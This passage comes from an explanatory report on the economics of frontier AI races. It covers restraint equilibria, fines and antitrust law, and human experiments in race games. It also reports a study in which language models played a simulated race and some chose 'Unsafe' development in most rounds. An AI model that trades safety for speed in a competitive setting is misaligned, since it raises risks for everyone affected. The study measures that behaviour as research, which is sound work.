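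Companies could shorten the lag by revealing their internal progress. The paper suggests placing a third party inside the company, such as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. This observer would not need the power to punish, because the other firm's response would be the punishment. So when the payoffs fall between the cutoffs, the developers may need an outside monitor but not an enforcer.

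*Racing to Ruin* reaches a less optimistic conclusion about delay. If news of a firm's decision to stop reaches its rival too slowly, there are equilibria in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. A firm that stops first falls behind its rival and remains exposed to the danger until the rival notices and stops too. Faster news rules out these equilibria, but each firm would still rather stop second.

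Restraint also depends on how much the firms trust each other. Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that would both stop immediately if they were sure of each other, but each thinks its rival might be the kind that never stops. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When it is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. At intermediate levels, stopping immediately and racing to disaster are both possible, and better monitoring can make things worse before it makes them better, because each firm loses less by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped, so neither wants to go first.

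A pause may also become harder to keep the longer it lasts. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two countries that agree to stop advancing their most capable AI but continue to buy chips. With more chips, a country that secretly resumes work can catch up with the frontier faster, so the other has less time to respond. In the main example, the trailing country would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause, but less than 6 months after two years. The agreement stops being worth its monitoring costs after about 19 months. It lasts almost 32 months if monitoring costs half as much, and never starts if it costs twice as much.

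The players in that model are states, but the mechanism also applies to companies, probably more strongly. When Gan assumes the trailing country has as much computing power as the leader, it catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Leading AI companies may be closer to one another in computing power than the two countries in Gan's main example.

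### What outside enforcement has to achieve

Restraint is hardest to sustain when rivals can't respond to a breach. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* describes such a case, in which three labs each decide once how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. A catastrophe at any lab ruins all of them, and arriving early improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize. When the labs race, they take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms the best human experts. Under a common rule that maximized their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 6 percent.

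These figures are illustrative, not forecasts. The 75 percent comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios about AI. The strength of the contest is set so that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research.

When three labs are racing, each accepts another month of delay only if it reduces the cumulative hazard (the monthly danger added up over the whole period) by at least 0.083. The labs acting together would accept it for a reduction of 0.0025. Most of the difference, 0.075, comes from competition for the commercial prize, and a smaller part comes from each lab counting only a third of the danger that its speed creates. The reduction a racing lab requires is 0.050 with two labs and 0.106 with four. A voluntary pledge to adopt the slower pace that the labs would choose together would therefore fail, because each lab would gain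 by speeding up again.

One remedy in the model involves no penalties. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and the labs would slow to the coordinated pace out of self-interest. Real publication is slower and less complete, and foreign rivals could read the findings too. Someone would also have to check that the labs weren't withholding their best results.

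The more familiar remedy is a fine. In the one-shot payoff table, the expected penalty (the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it) has to exceed 7 to keep mutual restraint stable and 12 to make restraint dominant. If the regulator misses some breaches, the fine itself has to be larger than these figures.

| Share of breaches the regulator catches | Fine that makes mutual restraint an equilibrium | Fine that makes restraint dominant |
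|---|---|---|
| All | above 7 | above 12 |
| Half | above 14 | above 24 |
| One in ten | above 70 | above 120 |

A company that races alone earns only 77, so it could not pay a fine of 120. When detection is that poor, no fine the company could pay would make restraint dominant. The regulator would have to inspect more often or use a different penalty, such as cutting off the company's access to chips.

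Fines can be much smaller if the developers also punish each other. In the repeated game, a fine of f for each round of racing lowers the discount factor needed for restraint from 7/12 (about 0.58) to (7 − f)/12. A fine of 1 lowers it to 0.5, which would restore restraint in the earlier example, where a 40 percent chance of the game ending had cut the developers' discount factor to 0.54. In a single play of the game, the developers would still race despite a fine of 1. Self-enforcing restraint and external enforcement are therefore not entirely separate options, because a weak regulator can secure restraint among developers that are already close to restraining each other.

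A regulator also has to define racing in terms of something it can observe. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) examines several possible rules, including four from the AI Futures Project:

- a temporary pause on making frontier models more capable, with all computing power going to customers
- minimum shares of computing power for customers and for published safety research, such as 70 and 25 percent
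- a delay, such as nine months, before a company can use a new model in its own AI research
- a limit on the risk that each company creates, such as a 1 percent chance of an existential catastrophe per month

A regulator could enforce the minimum shares only if it knew how a company uses its chips, and the delay only if it knew which model the company's researchers are using. The limit on risk comes closest to what matters, but it depends on outside assessors who can estimate a very uncertain number.

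### Existing sanctions and competition law

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, allows the European Commission to fine providers of general-purpose AI models up to 3 percent of their yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a large developer, that is far too small to remove the incentive to race in the payoff table. A company with a yearly turnover of $50 billion and a market value of $1 trillion would face a maximum fine of $1.5 billion. In the table, racing alone is worth 10 percent more than mutual restraint, which is $100 billion when applied to the company's value. The company would gain by racing even if it were certain to pay the maximum fine every year for decades.

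The fine punishes breaches of the Act's duties, such as assessing and reducing serious risks, reporting incidents and keeping documentation. A company that meets those duties can still develop as fast as it likes. As a stronger sanction, the Commission can require a provider to restrict or withdraw a model. The company could then lose its European customers, but it could still train more capable models elsewhere.

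The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is weaker still. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the voluntary accord on September 29, 2026, committing to four layers of safety controls and audits. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, it sets no penalties and no limit on how fast the companies develop AI, so they gain as much from speeding up as they did before.

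Audits could still reduce the danger by making labs do more safety work. In the same model, requiring every lab to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety, up from 5 percent, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 54 percent. The drop would be larger, but the labs respond by racing harder, raising the share they spend on capability research from 50 to 75 percent. With the same safety spending and a common rule on speed, the chance would be about 4 percent.

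Companies that went further and agreed with each other to slow down would run into competition law. The EU's founding treaties prohibit agreements between companies that limit "technical development". In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Fines for breaking these rules can reach 10 percent of a company's yearly turnover, so the maximum fine for an illegal agreement to slow down is higher than the AI Act's maximum for neglecting safety duties.

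American law is no more favorable to a joint pause. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and good intentions are a weak defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an association of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, which the association said would lead to unsafe work. The Court rejected the argument that competition itself was the danger, which is very close to what AI companies would have to argue to defend a joint pause. Their position would be especially awkward if the slowdown also raised their profits, the condition under which Abraham and colleagues find that restraint lasts.

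No court has ruled on a joint pause by AI developers, and an agreement on safety standards would probably fare better in court than one that limited the speed of development. Companies can generally match a rival's public conduct without any agreement, which is all the grim trigger requires. But they would find it hard to verify restraint without sharing information about unreleased models, and competition authorities might treat that sharing as evidence of collusion. A legislative exemption or clearance from the authorities could remove that risk. The government would then be helping companies hold back by permitting an agreement, even if it never punished anyone for breaking it.

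## Experiments with people and language models in race games

Patient players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma may hold back or race. Experiments show how often they do each under payoffs set by the experimenter.

### How often people cooperate in a repeated dilemma

*On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pools data from 15 papers in which 2,415 people made 157,170 choices in prisoner's dilemmas. In most of the experiments, a random draw after each round decided whether a pair would play another, so nobody knew which round would be last. The chance of another round acts as the discount factor, δ. When a game ended, each person started a new one, usually with a different partner.

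The next table shows how many people cooperated in the first round of a game, depending on whether the payoffs and δ allowed lasting cooperation to be an equilibrium.

| Game | Cooperation can't be an equilibrium | Cooperation can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| First | 34% | 51% |
| Seventh | 14% | 49% |
| Fifteenth | 17% | 53% |

People respond to the threat of future punishment. With experience, most of them stop cooperating in games where cooperation can't last. But even in games where it can, about half defect in the first round.

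Part of the remaining variation depends on how much a player loses by cooperating alone. Economists call cooperation "risk dominant" if the grim trigger strategy is better than always defecting for a player who thinks its partner is equally likely to do either. In the first round of the fifteenth game, 63 percent of people cooperated where cooperation was risk dominant, and 20 percent where it was not.

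With the sample payoffs used earlier (T = 77, R = 70, P = 65, S = 53), mutual restraint can be an equilibrium once δ reaches 0.58, but it is risk dominant only from 0.79. If δ is 0.65, a developer should choose the grim trigger over permanent racing only if it is at least 84 percent sure that its rival will do the same. If δ is 0.9, it needs to be only 24 percent sure. S, the payoff from holding back alone, doesn't affect the 0.58 threshold, but it strongly affects the other figures. Reducing what a company loses by holding back alone could therefore make restraint more likely even where it is already an equilibrium.

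Most people also used simple strategies. In 15 of the 17 treatments for which Dal Bó and Fréchette report strategies, three account for most of the play: always defecting, the grim trigger, and tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move. People were 12 percentage points more likely to cooperate with a new partner if their previous partner had opened by cooperating.

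The participants in these experiments are mostly students playing for small sums, which makes the results hard to apply to company boards. A bigger problem is that the students could practice. For one set of payoffs, the pooled estimates imply that increasing δ from about 0.1 to 0.9 raises cooperation by 13 percentage points among people playing their first game and by 61 points among people playing their fifteenth. Companies can't replay the race to AGI with new rivals, so the first-game figures, in which the prospect of retaliation makes much less difference, may be the better guide to how boards would behave.

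### A technology race with paid participants

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han reported an experiment that resembles the AI race more closely. They recruited participants online and paired them anonymously. Each participant acted for a company in a "technological race".

In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them forward by 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved them forward by 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one, which gives nine rounds on average. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Each player could see the other's past moves, progress and accumulated risk.

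Each Unsafe choice raised the player's own chance of a setback, which wiped out everything the player had earned in the race. The chance was a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group, multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe. With a maximum of 60 percent, a player who chose Unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30 percent risk. Only a winner or a tied player could suffer the setback, so a player who lost the race kept its earnings from the rounds.

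The payoffs in each round (T = 2.4, P = 2, R = 1, S = 0.6) form a deadlock. Fernández Domingos and Han calculate that mutual safety is better over a whole race only when the maximum risk exceeds about 13 percent, so the group with a 10 percent maximum faced no social dilemma.

The next table applies their formulas to players who choose Safe or Unsafe once and keep to it for the whole race.

| Maximum risk | T | R | P | S | Game |
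|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 109.4 | 59 | 61.2 | 5.4 | Deadlock |
| 60% | 48.6 | 59 | 27.2 | 5.4 | Stag hunt |
| 90% | 12.2 | 59 | 6.8 | 5.4 | Stag hunt |

By this measure, the race is a prisoner's dilemma only if the maximum risk is between about 13 and 51 percent, and none of the three groups fell in that range.

But participants could change their choice each round, which made cheating more tempting than the table suggests. Against an opponent who always plays Safe, a single Unsafe move wins the race by half a step. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90 percent, that move carries a 10 percent risk of a setback but raises the expected payoff from 59 to about 99. Once players can copy each other's moves, always playing Safe is not an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels.

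### What the participants did

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected people to play Safe more often with a 90 percent maximum than with a 60 percent maximum, and they expected each person's appetite for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict Unsafe play. The data supported neither.

From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time in both of those groups. The rate was 64 percent in the 10 percent group, which the researchers added after seeing that behavior in the first two groups differed from their model. The difference between 56 and 64 percent is statistically significant in a simple comparison but not in their regressions. The groups also took part on different dates, and South Africans made up 69 percent of the 10 percent group but 23 percent of the 60 percent group.

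With a 90 percent maximum, two players who always choose Unsafe earn about 7 units each on average, while two who always choose Safe earn 59. Participants still chose Unsafe more than half the time. Frequent racing is weak evidence of a prisoner's dilemma, because people may also race when matching a careful rival would earn them more.

The findings that give the paper its title are exploratory. The researchers looked for them after their predictions had failed, so a new experiment would have to confirm them. The main regressions cover 2,888 decisions that 338 participants made from the second round on.

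The clearest pattern is that players were more likely to choose Unsafe just after their opponent had done so. In one of the simpler regressions, an opponent's Unsafe move multiplies the odds that a player chooses Unsafe by about 2.3, which would raise a 50 percent chance to about 70 percent.

The evidence that falling behind leads to Unsafe play is weaker. In the most detailed regression, when both players have just played Safe, being one step further behind raises a 50 percent chance of choosing Unsafe to about 57 percent. This effect is significant in only one of the four regressions that include race position. Among players who have just chosen Unsafe, those further ahead are estimated to be slightly more likely to choose it again.

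Another regression, of the type the researchers preregistered, lets the general tendency toward Unsafe play vary between pairs. In this regression, the effect of the opponent's move is less than half as large as in the most detailed one, and both this effect and the effect of falling behind narrowly miss statistical significance. Fernández Domingos and Han also warn against treating any of these associations as causal, because each choice depends on the whole history of the race.

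If players do copy an opponent's Unsafe move, this supports the feedback loop that Abraham and colleagues describe, in which one actor speeds up and others feel pressure to follow. But copying doesn't show which game the players think they are in, because matching a rival is the best reply in a stag hunt and is also how tit-for-tat works in a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

In this experiment, a setback ruined a reckless winner but didn't affect a careful rival's earnings, whereas an AI catastrophe could harm every company, including those that lost the race. Because the loser couldn't suffer a setback, players could even protect themselves by losing. When the maximum risk of a setback was 90 percent, a good reply to an Unsafe opponent was to copy its moves and finish half a step behind.

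The participants decided alone, within two minutes and for a few pounds, so their choices are a poor guide to how often a company board would choose speed over safety. Their tendency to copy a rival is more likely to hold for boards, because earlier experiments found it with different people and payoffs. But a board also answers to investors and can talk to its rivals in public, and either of these could strengthen or weaken the tendency.

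### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, gave the same race to seven language models (*Humans Are More Diverse*, 2026). Each model played against itself, and the researchers compared 60 player histories per model, 420 in all, with 340 from the human experiment.

Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time. The rate was 17 percent for GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 54 percent for GPT-5.4-nano. The three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 percent.

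The models also differed in how they responded to risk. The next table gives the share of Unsafe choices at each maximum risk for the five models with a full breakdown. The human figures leave out the first round. The last row comes from Fernández Domingos and Han's simulation, in which players tend to copy whichever strategy earns more.

| Player | 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
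| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| Simulated population | 99% | 98% | 2% |

Claude Opus 5 came closest to the outcome best for both players. It chose Unsafe in nearly every decision at the lowest risk, where both players do better if both choose it, and in almost none at the highest, where both do better playing safe. But a model playing against itself faces an opponent that tends to reason the same way, so coordination is easier than it would be between two rival companies.

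Models and people can also behave differently when their averages are similar. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about as often as people did, but the opponent's last move was the strongest predictor of people's choices and only a weak predictor of the model's. Pham and colleagues used an algorithm to group the histories and found eleven common patterns of play. All eleven appeared among the human participants, while 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's histories fell into three.

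The models' choices also depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. In a separate test, the researchers described each company's executive as having one of six levels of risk appetite. Moving from the most cautious description to the boldest raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, measured risk appetite was almost unrelated to Unsafe play.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the race. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in detail on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model outside the group of seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 percent. A model can therefore give sensible-looking answers while losing track of who is ahead. These scores don't show whether larger models such as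 Claude Opus 5 have the same problem.

### Races with more than two companies

Pham and colleagues also ran 180 races with three, four or five companies, using only GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano.

| Model | Three companies | Four companies | Five companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16.2% Unsafe | 26.8% Unsafe | 21.9% Unsafe |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 83.7% Unsafe | 87.0% Unsafe | 84.0% Unsafe |

Neither model's tendency to race increased steadily as the number of companies grew. GPT-5.4-nano was far more reckless in this experiment than in the two-company race, but the researchers didn't run a matching two-company version, so something other than the number of rivals may have caused the difference.

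Larger races add rivals and also make caution less profitable, because the companies in a race share a fixed benefit each round, while Safe development has a fixed cost. Two careful companies each earn 1 unit per round, but five each lose 0.2.

Adding companies can also turn the race into a true prisoner's dilemma. With five companies and a 60 percent maximum risk, the earlier whole-race calculation gives a company a payoff of about 44 if it races alone, 18 if all five hold back, 11 if all five race and −4 if it alone holds back. Racing is the dominant strategy, although all five would do better if they all held back. Races with three or four companies have the same structure at that risk level.

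The models' behavior shows little sign of this change. The rate of Unsafe play in this test depended much more on the model than on the game. For each number of companies, both models' rates at 60 percent were within about 9 percentage points of their rates at 10 and 90 percent, where the calculation gives a deadlock and a stag hunt, respectively.

GPT-5-nano showed something like the fear of falling behind. When given no description of its executive, it chose Unsafe 20 percent of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead, and 33 percent when it was last. With bolder executives, the pattern reversed. The researchers suspect this is because a company that often plays Unsafe is more likely to be in the lead already.

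### Role-playing the race

Role-playing exercises let players do things that a payoff table leaves out, such as stealing a rival's model or asking a government to step in. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* draws on 43 sessions of one such exercise, Intelligence Rising, held between September 2020 and July 2024.

Players usually formed teams of two or three, each representing a government, such as that of the United States or China, or a technology company. Each turn, every team chose up to two policy actions and decided how to divide its AI research effort. The teams committed to their moves simultaneously and could keep some secret. A facilitator then decided what happened.

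The companies generally ended up racing each other. They emphasized safety when dealing with governments but often gave it low priority internally. Cooperation was hard and usually came only after a government intervened, for example by partnering with a company or nationalizing it. Even when the players had agreed to slow down, they struggled to trust each other and often deceived each other. These results fit premise 4 of the dilemma argument, that companies cannot make a binding agreement.

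Other patterns count against premise 1, that a developer benefits from racing alone. Several teams often reached the most advanced level of AI at the same time, so no single winner took everything. Theft of model weights or secret techniques was among the most common events, and it would also shorten a leader's advantage.

The three facilitators reconstructed these patterns largely from memory, with written records for only 17 of the 43 games, and they don't report how often each pattern occurred. They also helped design the exercise, judged the players' moves and wrote the paper, and they acknowledge pushing the stories in particular directions. Five of the games took place at effective altruism conferences, where many people already worry about AI risk.

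At least 39 of the games included someone who worked in AI development or governance or was training to, and four were for groups from AI companies. These players probably understood the choices facing a company board better than students or online participants would. But they had no customers or shares to lose, and someone curious about how a race might go wrong can play a reckless chief executive without facing the consequences. The games are therefore better evidence of the moves a company might consider than of how likely its directors are to make them.

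## Market evidence on whether a frontier lead lasts

In the two-country model, the gain from racing alone (premise 1) and the loss from holding back alone (premise 2) both grow with A − B, the extra value of coming first instead of second. For companies, much of that value is money. A company with the best model may attract more customers and earn more while its lead lasts, keep some of those customers after a rival catches up, or use its better AI to speed up its research and stay ahead.

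### How long a lead lasts

The research institute Epoch AI combines the results of more than 50 tests into one score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In July 2026, Epoch AI researcher Jaeho Lee measured how long each top-scoring model had held the lead. Lee found that OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it. Seventeen models, starting with Claude 3 Opus, had taken the lead by June 2026. Their median time in the lead was about seven weeks, and the longest among them was 98 days, by OpenAI's o1.

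These figures count models rather than companies. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead changed hands 17 times, but often one OpenAI model replaced another. In a later set of dated scores from Epoch AI, the leading company changed only nine times.

| Company on top | Since | Days on top |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | March 2023 | 352 |
| Anthropic | February 2024 | 40 |
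| OpenAI | April 2024 | 72 |
| Anthropic | June 2024 | 84 |
| OpenAI | September 2024 | 200 |
| Google | March 2025 | 16 |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | 216 |
| Google | November 2025 | 23 |
| OpenAI | December 2025 | 180 |
| Anthropic | June 2026 | still leading in July 2026 |

By this count, OpenAI was ahead on 86 percent of the days between March 2023 and June 2026, but it had to keep releasing better models to stay ahead. During its leads of 216 and 180 days, it set a new record every six to eight weeks on average.

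Some of the changes in the lead are too small to mean much. Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 by only 0.3 points, well within the margin of error. In Lee's data, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro was still slightly ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, but later scores put Fable 5 ahead by 0.8 points. Lee notes that several leads would be moderately longer if he counted only statistically significant changes. The index also covers only models that outsiders can test, so it would not show that a company was far ahead with a model it kept private.

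### How quickly others catch up

In a memo leaked in May 2023, a Google researcher warned that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat", or lasting barrier against competitors, because outside developers were quickly reproducing their results with free models. Free models were still close behind three years later. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI found that from January to May 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were on average four months behind the best closed models. An earlier Epoch study found a lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

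Four months is a low estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Edwards and Emberson counted an open-weight model as caught up if the older closed model was not significantly better. When they required the open-weight model to score strictly higher, the lag grew to six months. The average gap was 8 points, and the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the gap equals nearly seven months of progress. Edwards and Emberson add that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers aim more directly at the public ones, and that companies with closed models don't always release their best ones.

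Catching up also gets cheaper. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms cut the computing power needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. The price of processing text with AI has also fallen 97 percent since the end of 2024, according to data from the investment research firm Morningstar cited in Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. OpenAI cut its prices fivefold in July 2026, and Anthropic lowered the price of its Opus models by 20 percent in September. Even so, the Chinese company Moonshot offered its Kimi K3.1 Pro at half the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

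Rivals may also be learning from the leader's product. Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7 percent of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, these customers probably include other AI companies that train their models on Claude's answers. That share of Anthropic's $33 billion revenue in the first nine months of the year is about $2 billion.

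The economist DeLong argues in *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI* that if the top model's edge over other models has shrunk from 26 to 6 percent, AI is no longer a winner-take-all market. That seems right for any single model. But a small edge can still be worth a lot of money if customers care about it, and the revenue figures suggest that many do.

### What a lead earns

Until October 2026, most public figures for AI companies' revenue were run rates, which usually multiply a recent month's revenue by 12. When a company is growing fast, its run rate is higher than its revenue over the past year. Anthropic's run rate was $9 billion at the end of 2025, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, but its revenue for that year was $4.6 billion. Futurum Group also warns that Anthropic counts revenue gross while some rivals count it net.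 If a customer pays $100 for Claude through a reseller that keeps $20, the gross revenue is $100 and the net revenue is $80.

Anthropic's prospectus for its planned stock market listing, published on October 26, 2026, gives much firmer numbers. The company earned $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, about 14 times as much as in the first half of 2025, and another $16.8 billion in the third quarter.

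None of these sources measures how a model's rank affects its company's revenue, but Anthropic's annualized revenue can be roughly compared with its position on Epoch's index.

| Date | Anthropic's annualized revenue | Points behind the leading model |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | nearly $1 billion | 8.4 |
| May 2025 | $3 billion | 4.0 |
| December 2025 | $9 billion | 5.1 |
| May 2026 | $47 billion | 4.0 |
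| Third quarter of 2026 | $67 billion | 0 in July |

The first two revenue figures come from unnamed sources quoted by Reuters, according to Silicon UK's *Anthropic 'Reaches $3bn' AI Revenue Rate, Spurred By Business*. The last figure is the third quarter's revenue multiplied by four.

Anthropic's revenue grew almost fiftyfold while another company held the top score on a general index. Just after Anthropic took the lead, its revenue growth slowed from 145 percent in the second quarter of 2026 to 45 percent in the third. So the top score is neither necessary for fast growth nor enough to sustain it.

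Customers pay for particular abilities, and Anthropic's strength was coding. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi blames the slower third quarter mainly on models that were less useful in practice than their rivals. Users disliked several versions of Opus, and Fable's rules on keeping customer data put some of them off. Seasonal demand may also have contributed. On this account, customers respond to quality, but the index measures it badly.

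Being close to the frontier still seems to matter a great deal. More than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in its most recent quarter came from models less than six months old, which shows how fast customers move to a better model when one appears. The figure overstates how much revenue the company would have lost without those models, because many customers would have kept using the older versions.

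According to Vercel, a platform for software developers, open models processed more than half of its AI text traffic in August 2026, up from 13 percent in April, yet nearly two-thirds of the spending still went to Anthropic. Developers apparently moved simple, high-volume work to cheap models and kept paying for the best model where quality mattered. That split may not last, because *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) judged in August that the latest open models could do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's rise.

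### Whether customers stay

ChatGPT is the best evidence that an early lead can win customers who stay. In December 2025, three years after its launch, it had about 800 million monthly users and Claude had 20 million, according to Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic’s IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI’s*. By then, Anthropic and Google had each topped Epoch's index twice. Most people who use a chatbot for everyday questions probably don't notice a difference of a few points on the index, and they have little reason to leave a product they already know.

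OpenAI's managers acted as though they could lose those users. When Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" and paused work on advertising, shopping tools and other projects so that staff could improve ChatGPT. OpenAI took back the top score 23 days after losing it, though a model released that soon was probably well under way before the code red.

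Business customers have been less loyal. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic lays the groundwork for $300Bn IPO* (2025) puts OpenAI's share of business use at 50 percent in 2023 and 25 percent in 2025, behind Anthropic's 32 percent and just ahead of Google's 20 percent. It doesn't name a source for these figures, so they are only a rough guide. If they are approximately right, OpenAI lost half its share in about two years despite starting far ahead.

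Anthropic's own customers could leave just as easily. Five of them provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and many customers have no long-term contract (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026, *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement*). However, the prospectus reports a net revenue retention rate of about 900 percent. This means that a group of customers that spent $100 on Claude a year earlier now spends about $900, even after subtracting those who left (The Indian Express, *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*). Most existing customers were therefore willing to buy more, at least while Claude was good at what they wanted. The retention rate can't show whether they would stay with a weaker product.

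Several companies have fallen behind and recovered. Google's best model trailed GPT-4 by 11 points in May 2023 and took the lead less than two years later. Others have not come back:

- **Mistral**, a French company, was 2.5 points behind the leader in July 2024. Its newest models were 12 points behind in May 2025 and 19 points behind in April 2026, which is more than a year of progress.
- **Meta** was only a point behind in July 2024 and nearly 12 behind in April 2025. It cut the gap to 6 points a year later, but by July 2026 it was 8 behind again.
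- **xAI**, Elon Musk's company, came within a point of the lead in July 2025. Its new model a year later was almost 9 points behind.

Wealth helps a company survive a long lag, but it doesn't fully explain which companies recover, since Meta is far richer than Mistral and has still not led. Google and Meta can rely on advertising revenue while their models are behind, whereas Anthropic earns substantially all of its revenue from AI. Premise 2 therefore probably applies more strongly to Anthropic and OpenAI than to their richest rivals.

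### Investor pressure

A company with the best model can raise money more easily, buy more chips and use them to train the next model. To get the chips, it has to promise payments years before it knows what customers will spend, and those promises make it harder to slow down later.

Since late 2025 Anthropic has committed to pay at least $417 billion to rent chips and servers, whatever happens to its business. That is nearly 13 years of revenue at the pace of early 2026. The New York Times puts the total at up to $807 billion, including contracts that are conditional or that Anthropic can cancel. The largest payments, to SpaceX, are also partly flexible. Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once all the promised capacity is running, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports, but from 2027 it can leave one of its SpaceX deals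 with 90 days' notice.

A delay of some months would not bankrupt Anthropic, which had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026. Even if the $417 billion fell due over only seven years, payments would average about $5 billion a month. Leaving aside wages and other costs, the cash would cover more than two years of those payments with no revenue. OpenAI looked more exposed in December 2025, when it planned to spend $1.4 trillion on computing power and forecast an operating loss of $74 billion for 2028.

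Cheap rivals threaten Anthropic's value, which investors put at $61 billion in mid-2025 and $965 billion in May 2026. Estimates made before the listing fell from $2 trillion in mid-August to about $1.5 trillion in late October, as growth slowed and those rivals improved. The lower estimate is about 22 times the company's annualized third-quarter revenue, which makes sense only if investors expect revenue to keep rising steeply.

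Such a valuation makes delaying alone far more costly than delaying along with rivals. If every company waited six months, and Anthropic's future profits arrived six months late but were otherwise unchanged, investors who want a 10 percent annual return would value the company about 5 percent lower, a loss of roughly $70 billion. If Anthropic waited alone, it would bear the same loss and also lose customers to its rivals. The $500 billion fall between August and October had several causes, but it gives an idea of how strongly investors react to signs that a company is falling behind.

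Investors can't simply order Anthropic to race. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, the founders will hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, and an independent trust can elect most of the board. The company has $132 billion available, so it doesn't urgently need new money. According to the prospectus, Anthropic also delayed training a powerful model over security concerns. But a lower share price would make raising the next round of capital and paying staff in shares more expensive, which gives directors a reason to care about the price even without orders from investors.

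Yeni Şafak reports that Anthropic warns investors its safety work might make its models improve more slowly than those of less cautious rivals. The warning shows that the company expects investors to see restraint as a disadvantage. It isn't evidence that the slowdown has happened, because companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

### Whether AI-assisted research makes a lead grow

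A seven-week lead would be worth much more if it helped the leading lab build its next model faster. The lab's AI would do more of the research, the next model would widen the gap, and rivals might never catch up. Thezvi reads the prospectus to mean that this feedback loop is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it.

Anthropic reports that Claude wrote 90 percent of the contributions to its code in September 2026, and that the company's average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. But more code doesn't mean proportionally more progress, since much of it may be routine or work that nobody would have bothered to do by hand. An outside estimate for OpenAI, reported by Epoch AI, is more modest. Jaeho Lee and Thomas Kwa found that people working on Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, merged very-high-effort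 code on about 8 percent of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2 percent a year earlier.

The index's top score has risen in a nearly straight line since September 2024, although AI's share of the coding grew enormously over that period. AI may have been making up for research problems that were getting harder, or the index may measure speed poorly at the top of its scale. Either way, the leaders have not widened their lead over everyone else. OpenAI was 7.5 points ahead of its nearest rival when it released o1 in December 2024, 3 points ahead with GPT-5 in August 2025 and 6 points ahead with GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, but Anthropic passed it less than two months later.

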